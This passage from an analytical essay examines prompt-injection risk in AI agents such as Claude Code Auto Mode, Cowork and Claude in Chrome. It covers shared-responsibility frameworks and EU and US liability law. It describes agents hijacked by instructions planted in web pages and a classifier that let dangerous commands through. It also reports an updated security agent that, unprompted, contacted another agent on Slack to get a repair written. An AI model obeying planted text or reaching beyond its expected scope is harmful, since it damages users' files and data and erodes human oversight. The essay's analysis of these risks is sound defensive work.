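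It is also unclear how much this early use taught Anthropic about attackers. Anthropic told NIST that the threats it listed came from its own research and testing "rather than observed incidents". Wide use has taught it about users, including how rarely they refuse a permission prompt. Anthropic also monitors live traffic to block attacks, so it may learn more from customers as attackers take an interest in the product. But most of the benefit goes to later customers, after the first ones hit by a new attack have borne the loss.

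### How a temporary risk becomes normal

A company that accepts a risk during a trial may never revisit the decision. In passages from the December 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), Rehberger describes this "normalization of deviance" across the industry and argues that AI companies treat model output as reliable even though models don't consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so vendors and their customers relax, and some drop human oversight because "it worked last time". In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

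Auto Mode's history fits part of this account. Anthropic first offered it as an option, mainly for people who were already skipping permission checks, and wrote that it could not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Anthropic has since made it the default on several plans, first in Claude Code and then in most Claude apps.

Anthropic can fairly reply that it examined this change at length, whereas Rehberger describes a drift that nobody examines. It paid for outside tests and published failures as well as successes. It also doesn't treat the relative lack of attacks so far as proof of safety, since it told NIST that attacks would become more frequent and sophisticated as agents gained access to more valuable things.

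The original rule was that a person would check each risky action. People largely stopped checking, and Anthropic then measured Auto Mode against "an average user clicking through prompts". Auto Mode can improve on what users were doing and still give much less protection than the old rule was meant to provide. A person who read the 1,053 dangerous commands should have refused nearly all of them, including most of the 116 that the classifier allowed.

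The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher. In August 2025, he wrote that no existing agent was secure against these attacks and that most people building agents were "just pretending" the problem didn't exist (quoted in Willison, 2025). The charge of pretending doesn't fit Anthropic or OpenAI very well, since both have published warnings and test results, but companies can openly acknowledge a problem and still grow used to it.

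Willison predicted that in 2026 coding agents would suffer a disaster comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and wrote in August that he would dearly like to be wrong. If Rehberger is right, a year without such a disaster wouldn't show that the vendors' practices were safe.

### Who has agreed to bear the risk?

In Clinton's words, a risk is deliberately accepted "by humans with the authority to accept it". The people exposed to a hijacked agent differ greatly in whether they have that authority.

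| Who is exposed | Who usually chose the agent | What they can control | Have they agreed to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | The machine, network, tools and login details | Mostly |
| Employee | The employer | Whatever the administrator leaves open | Often not |
| Consumer | The consumer | Permissions for apps and tools | Partly |
| Person whose data the agent holds | Somebody else | Nothing | No |

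Developers come closest to giving informed consent, because they can read the documentation, build a sandbox and decide which login details to leave out of it. But they lack a good way to compare products. In April, Anthropic wrote that no rigorous standard method existed for comparing agents' resistance to injection, and that companies' own tests were not independently verified. A month earlier, it had told NIST that without standard methods, organisations in regulated sectors "cannot make informed risk-acceptance decisions". If a bank's security staff can't make an informed decision, a person installing an agent at home probably can't either.

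Employees often have little say in the risk. Garner Health, which Anthropic presents as an example customer, made Auto Mode the default for all 550 employees. An employer can reasonably accept risks to its own files, and a central decision may be safer than 550 separate ones. But Clinton writes that when an employee uses Cowork, the person "at the keyboard is accountable for the outcome". On Enterprise plans, administrators can stop agents from deleting or sending things, limit each group's access and disconnect outside services for everyone at once. If an employee asks for a summary of a document and the agent obeys instructions hidden in it, the employee may have had none of those controls and done nothing careless.

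Clinton seems mainly concerned with tracing actions. If no person is answerable for what an agent does, a company may be unable to explain an incident afterwards. That is a good reason to record whose account the agent was using, but not to blame the account's owner for an attack they couldn't see. Employees can also put their employers at risk by connecting an agent to company data without telling anyone.

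Consumers choose for themselves, but the product can change afterwards. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic respond to security incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, keeping the same tools, permissions and instructions. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human had arrived. Then, for the first time, it contacted another agent on Slack, a workplace chat service, and asked it to write a repair. A person reviewed the repair, so it did no harm. Anthropic concluded that companies should limit what an agent can reach instead of relying on what the current model seems able to do. A home user who accepted the risks of one model may likewise face a different risk after an update, without having been asked about it. The new risk is often smaller, because newer models tend to resist injection better.

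No warning reaches the people whose messages, addresses or medical details are in the user's files. Backslash Security, which thinks customers share responsibility for security, cites a 2017 leak in which the data company Deep Root Analytics exposed 198 million American voter records. Deep Root had stored them in Amazon's cloud without turning on the available protections. Backslash reasonably blames Deep Root, but the voters hadn't chosen its settings or signed up for Amazon's cloud. A user who lets an agent read their email similarly exposes everyone whose messages are in the inbox, and can't consent for those people.

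### What shared responsibility means in the cloud

Cursor defended its handling of Mindgard's report by appealing to "shared responsibility", an idea from cloud computing. Under Amazon's version, the AWS *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS protects the infrastructure that runs its services, and customers protect what they put there. The division depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual server has to update its operating system and configure its firewall. For simple storage, AWS maintains the operating system, and the customer manages the data, encryption options and permissions. AWS fixes flaws in the infrastructure, while customers patch their own systems and applications.

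This division is reasonably fair because customers can look up which tasks are theirs and have controls that work. If Deep Root had restricted access to its files, Amazon's software would have denied access to strangers regardless of how they worded their requests.

Backslash Security thinks Anthropic has drawn "the same line for AI agents" in its April article, but that seems too generous. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, its instructions and guardrails, its tools and its environment, and writes that security depends on choices by everyone involved. This helps explain where things can go wrong, but it doesn't specify who must act when the model follows a stranger's instructions.

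Some of the customer's controls over an agent work like Deep Root's. If an administrator removes the ability to delete records through a connected service, no planted text can restore it, although Clinton notes that an agent might still delete things through a browser or the command line. But no customer has a setting that stops the model from treating a stranger's words as an instruction. In cloud terms, that weakness is part of the infrastructure, which the provider looks after.

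Microsoft's version for AI supports the same conclusion. It generally assigns security duties to whoever performs the task, and it advises organisations to start with finished products because these leave the customer with the least responsibility and need the least expertise. By that logic, a Cowork subscriber should have less responsibility for security than a developer using Anthropic's computer-use tool. But Anthropic provides the subscriber with no sandbox for computer use and holds them responsible for everything Claude does. Microsoft does ask for more emphasis on users' accountability, because users influence AI systems more than they influence ordinary software. That makes sense for requests a user types, but not for planted instructions, which come from someone else.

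The most detailed attempt to divide responsibility for agents comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* lists Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the coalition's founders. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), approved in May, works through a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. Under the framework, the company that made the model is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The application's developer is responsible for guardrails and for what data the chatbot can reach, and the organisation using it is responsible for classifying its data and responding to the incident. CoSAI wants these responsibilities assigned in advance because otherwise each party blames another.

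CoSAI also moves accountability away from the user as an agent becomes more independent. If a person starts every action, that person or their organisation remains accountable. Once the agent carries out approved plans, or works within guardrails while someone watches, the application's developer becomes accountable for its behaviour. If people deal only with exceptions, the agent platform's provider shares that accountability. The customer still has to set limits on what the agent may do.

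CoSAI doesn't classify Auto Mode, but it looks much like that last arrangement. The classifier reviews actions, and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if the classifier blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic is both the application developer and the platform provider for Claude Code, so on CoSAI's scale it took on more of the accountability for what Claude does when it made Auto Mode the default. That is hard to reconcile with leaving users responsible for all of it.

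The framework doesn't necessarily represent every member's views, and CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to regulation, contracts and company policy. The Cloud Security Alliance followed in June with its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), because its existing scheme, which divides 247 security objectives among five kinds of organisation, was not designed for agents. Written divisions of responsibility for agents therefore now exist, but an industry body's framework binds a vendor only if the vendor adopts it, whereas AWS's customers can hold AWS to the division it published for its own services.

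Without such a commitment, a vendor can decide what it is responsible for after the report arrives. In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* complained that AI vendors "almost universally" told the author's researchers that the flaws they reported were not the vendors' problem. The vendors accepted responsibility for the security of the model but treated prompt injection, among other things, as out of scope. The author's company finds such flaws, and "almost universally" is a poor description of the public record, in which vendors repaired quite a few. Still, the position described is odd, because a vendor that answers for the model's security should also answer for its tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources. CoSAI's framework assigns responsibility that way.

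### When would the label be a fair defence?

An experimental label can justify leaving some risk with users, if the vendor runs the product like an experiment. That would mean meeting roughly these conditions:

- The vendor limits the release to people who can contain the damage, and announces what safety result would end the trial. Anthropic's first thousand Chrome users were a limited group of this kind, though being experienced with Claude is not the same as being able to isolate it.
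- It doesn't promote the product for work that its own safety advice tells people to avoid.
- The main protections work when nobody is watching, and are on from the start. Users can loosen them, but they don't have to build a sandbox to be safe.
- The vendor remains responsible for the model. It accepts reports of hijacking, tells users about repairs, and asks for their agreement again if a new model or default greatly increases the risk.
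- Other people's private data stays out of the agent's reach unless something other than the model's judgement stops the agent from sending it away.

Anthropic's October 2024 release for developers came reasonably close to being fair. Developers could understand the warning, and the demonstration program came with a container. But Anthropic set no safety test for ending the beta and didn't promise to treat a hijacked agent as a flaw.

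The experimental label is much harder to defend for computer use in Cowork, which gives ordinary subscribers no sandbox and relies partly on their vigilance. It would be easier to defend if Claude worked on a separate virtual desktop, containing only the files the user had copied there, until the user chose to give it access to their real desktop.

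## Do warnings and disclaimers protect vendors in law?

A vendor can tell users that they are responsible for everything an agent does, but a court or regulator may disagree. Disclaimers protect vendors considerably in the United States, where the licence terms often determine who pays for lost files. They protect vendors much less in the European Union, where a company cannot use a contract to escape liability to a consumer harmed by its defective product. The main EU rules are so new that no court has applied them to a hijacked agent.

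### Prompt injection under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Prompt injection fits this definition because a model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources is a susceptibility, whether or not anyone can find a faulty line of code or write a patch.

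The Act also has a narrower category, the exploitable vulnerability, which an attacker could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), by European Commission staff, gives the example of a phone whose password check an attacker can skip only by physically tampering with the device. The maker might reasonably conclude that this flaw is not exploitable in practice. An attacker may be able to hijack an agent, however, just by publishing a web page. The vendor would have a better argument that the flaw is not exploitable if a sandbox kept the hijacked agent from doing harm, because the staff treat existing controls as relevant.

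### Which agents are products?

The Act covers products, but software that runs remotely is usually a service. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the Commission's final guidance, installed apps and browser extensions are products, while a web application used only through a browser generally is not. The guidance, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the authorities are expected to consult it.

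Remote processing counts as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's maker is responsible for its design. Applied to agents, these rules probably give the following results:

| Agent | Likely status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Claude's desktop app, including Cowork | Product, together with the Anthropic servers it depends on |
| Claude in Chrome | Product, because it is a browser extension |
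| Operator, which people used through a website | Online service, outside the Act |
| A developer's desktop agent that uses another company's model | The developer's program is a product, but the model service probably is not part of it |

A small developer could therefore be responsible under the Act for an agent even if only another company can retrain the agent's model. Larger cloud providers have security duties under a separate EU directive, but those duties concern how the providers manage their own risks.

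### Reporting attacks

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or mitigation. They must also inform affected users. These duties cover products already on the market by that date.

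A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger the duty. The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, and Rehberger attacked his own machine.

Calling a flaw a known issue doesn't remove the duty to report either. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer that knew of a vulnerability before 11 September must still report it if it learns of an attack afterwards, unless it already knew of active exploitation before that date. A vendor might therefore argue that it need not report new attacks because all prompt injection is one vulnerability, which it has long known was being exploited. Neither the Act's definitions nor the published summaries of the guidance settle how broadly a vendor may define a vulnerability.

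That argument may not help much, because manufacturers must also report severe incidents, including those that have led to the "introduction or execution of malicious code" on a user's systems. If an attacker used an agent to run malware on a customer's computer, the vendor would probably have to report the incident even if it refused to call prompt injection a vulnerability.

The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. The Commission takes this to mean when an initial assessment has given the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) points out that ENISA's reporting platform does not yet record that moment, so a vendor will need its own records to prove it reported in time.

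### The main duties, from December 2027

The Act's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess each product's risks, ship it with secure default settings, and handle its vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter. They will also have to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities where the risk assessment shows that this requirement applies.

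Read literally, that last rule could keep every general-purpose agent off the market, since vendors know that injections sometimes work. The authorities are unlikely to go that far, because the guidance accepts that some risk will always remain. But Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, manufacturers must measure risk against a regulatory threshold, not against their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available safeguards are not enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

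This directly challenges the usual cost-based reasons for accepting a risk. A vendor could still accept a small remaining risk, but it would have to show that the product was secure enough for its users.

A warning can be a lawful response to some vulnerabilities. European Commission staff list updated manuals, advisories and instructions for disabling a feature among the possible remedies, and they do not expect a patch for every flaw. For a serious flaw, such as one that lets remote attackers run any code on a smart-home hub, they suggest that the manufacturer may have to provide an immediate patch as well as guidance. In exceptional cases, a manufacturer that cannot adequately address a very serious vulnerability may have to withdraw or recall the product.

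Vendors also can't narrow the risk assessment just by warning against certain uses. The assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable use as well as the intended purpose, and a company's promotional statements help define that purpose. Anthropic has presented filing expenses as a job for Claude, so a regulator could reasonably expect the company to assess the risks of that job, despite its warning about financial matters.

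Products released before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless their makers substantially modify them after that date. The Commission's staff give the example of a television sold in mid-2027 that gains the ability to control a smart home in 2029. The maker must then bring it into compliance. Agents gain abilities much faster than televisions, so few agents are likely to stay exempt for long.

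### How long can a beta last?

The Act lets a company release unfinished software that does not meet its requirements for a limited period "required for testing purposes". The company must include a visible notice stating that the software does not comply with the Act and will not be available for anything other than testing. The Act's preamble adds that the company should assess the risks first and meet the security and vulnerability-handling requirements as far as possible.

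A label such as "beta" or "research preview" would not be enough, because users could not tell from it that the product doesn't comply with the law. The Act sets no maximum length for a beta, so one as long as Anthropic's would not automatically break the rule. But the vendor would have to explain what it was still testing, and it would have difficulty showing that the software was available only for testing if customers were paying to use it for real work.

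A vendor might argue instead that a preview is not on the market. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, excluded unfinished code that a developer shares for testing or review. Microchip's *Securing the Intangibles*, a chip maker's guide to the Act that draws on the July guidance, describes the same exclusion. But the draft also treated code that a manufacturer provides to customers commercially as being on the market, and a preview offered to millions of paying subscribers seems closer to that case.

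### The Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates manufacturers, but compensation for their customers comes under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December to close a one-day gap between the old and new rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

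Software counts as a product under the directive. DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice of the directive's publication, highlights a passage in the preamble that treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers and includes software used through the cloud. An agent that runs entirely on a website could therefore fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act but still expose its maker to a claim for damages.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's labelling and instructions, so a warning can help the vendor. They must also consider its design, foreseeable use and cybersecurity requirements, so warning about a danger does not automatically excuse that danger.

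The directive rules out several other defences:

- A contract cannot exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.
- The manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the damage.
- A manufacturer that still controls its software cannot escape liability because the defect arose after release, if the cause was an update or the lack of one needed for safety.

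A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It is of little use against prompt injection, because a vendor that warns users about the problem has already discovered it. The defence does not cover a defect that could be discovered but not fixed.

The directive's main limitation is the kinds of damage it covers. Only people, not companies, can claim, and they can claim for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes. An attack like Zenity's on Comet, which copied files without damaging them, would not by itself give the victim a claim under the directive, though data-protection law might.

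### Licences and lawsuits in the United States

American sellers of goods normally make an implied promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, they can cancel that promise by selling the goods "as is" or by disclaiming it conspicuously. Courts have often applied these rules to software licences, which also commonly cap what the vendor will pay and exclude indirect losses.

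Courts generally enforce such terms, sometimes with harsh results. In *M. A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company submitted a bid that was $1.95 million too low because of a bug in its bidding software. Timberline had known of the bug and sent a newer version to some other customers. Washington's supreme court still held Mortenson to the licence, which limited its recovery to the licence fee.

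Consumers have somewhat more protection than construction companies. Massachusetts, for example, does not let sellers disclaim the implied promise in consumer sales. Courts elsewhere can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term. The Code presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair, but it makes no such presumption about lost files.

A user might try to avoid the licence by suing in tort, the law of civil wrongs, but many states bar tort claims for purely financial loss. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled under maritime law that when a product damages only itself, a commercial buyer must rely on contract law. State courts apply versions of this rule to other products. The rule usually permits claims for damage to other property, so the user would have to convince the court that computer files are property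 separate from the agent.

Judges have disagreed about a similar question in insurance cases. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that a company had suffered physical damage when a power cut erased programming from its computers' memory. Three years later, in a dispute over customers' claims that an AOL program had disrupted their computers, a federal appeals court found that data and software were not tangible property. Neither ruling decides a tort claim against an AI company.

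If a court did allow a product-liability claim, a warning would be only a partial defence. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a vendor must adopt a safer design if one is reasonably available, rather than rely on a warning. A user could argue that a sandbox or a block on newly downloaded programs was such a design. The vendor might blame the attacker, but its warning would show that it had foreseen the attack.

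### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, regardless of their licence terms. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found it to be 53% accurate. A vendor that advertises a success rate against injections likewise needs evidence that the rate applies to the product it is selling. A frank warning reduces the risk of misleading consumers, unless the company's advertising contradicts it.

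A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Users can't easily avoid an instruction they never see, though a vendor would argue that they could have avoided the injury by leaving the agent off. Anthropic also found that testers approved most dangerous commands, which weakens the argument that approval prompts let users protect themselves.

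The closest precedent may be the FTC's 2013 case against the phone maker HTC. The FTC alleged that software HTC installed on its phones let other apps use permissions the owner had never given them, including permission to record sound. HTC's software was a confused deputy, as a hijacked agent is. HTC settled and agreed to release patches, so no court ruled on the FTC's legal theory.

In a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC can treat poor security as an unfair practice. Two years later, however, a judge dismissed an unfairness claim against the router maker D-Link because the FTC had not identified any consumer who had been harmed. The FTC may also be less willing to pursue AI companies now. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the administration's AI policy. Consumers cannot sue under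 the FTC Act, but many states have similar laws that let them sue.

### One set of destroyed files under both systems

Suppose a company releases a new desktop agent in February 2027 as a "research preview". A subscriber who pays 20 dollars or euros a month asks it to compare bicycle prices. The agent follows instructions planted in a web page and runs a program that destroys the subscriber's family photographs and business accounts. A specialist charges 1,500 to recover the photographs. The licence disclaims all warranties and limits the company's liability to the past year's fees, which come to at most 240.

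| Question | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Can the licence limit the claim? | No, for damage the directive covers | Usually, subject to state law and fairness |
| Do the photographs count as damage? | Yes | Unsettled in tort |
| Do the business accounts count? | No, though national law may offer another claim | Unsettled in tort |
| Does the attacker's role reduce liability? | No | Possibly, if the attack was unforeseeable |
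| Does the warning defeat the claim? | Undecided | Undecided for agents |

In the EU, the subscriber would have a good chance of recovering the 1,500. The subscriber would normally have to prove that the agent was defective and caused the loss, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if the agent obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or if a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company could rebut that presumption. Compensation for the sentimental value of any permanently lost photographs would depend on national law.

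The company's best argument would be that the subscriber was at fault for ignoring its advice, since the directive allows a court to reduce compensation for such fault. That argument would be more convincing if the subscriber had switched off a sandbox than if the company had never provided one.

The company would probably have to report the attack within 24 hours of learning about it. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties would not yet apply, so the subscriber could not use a breach of them to have the agent presumed defective. By 2028, someone with a newly released agent might be able to do so.

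If the licence held up, an American subscriber could recover at most 240 dollars, and only by proving a claim that the disclaimer had not excluded. Few people would hire a lawyer for that amount. The attacker would be liable too, but the subscriber would first have to find them.

Courts have barely begun to consider such cases. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed, but that lawsuit concerned a teenager's death, so limits on recovering financial losses did not block the claims. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, filed that November, does involve Comet's agent, but it concerns whether the agent may enter Amazon's website on a customer's behalf, not who pays when a stranger takes control of it.
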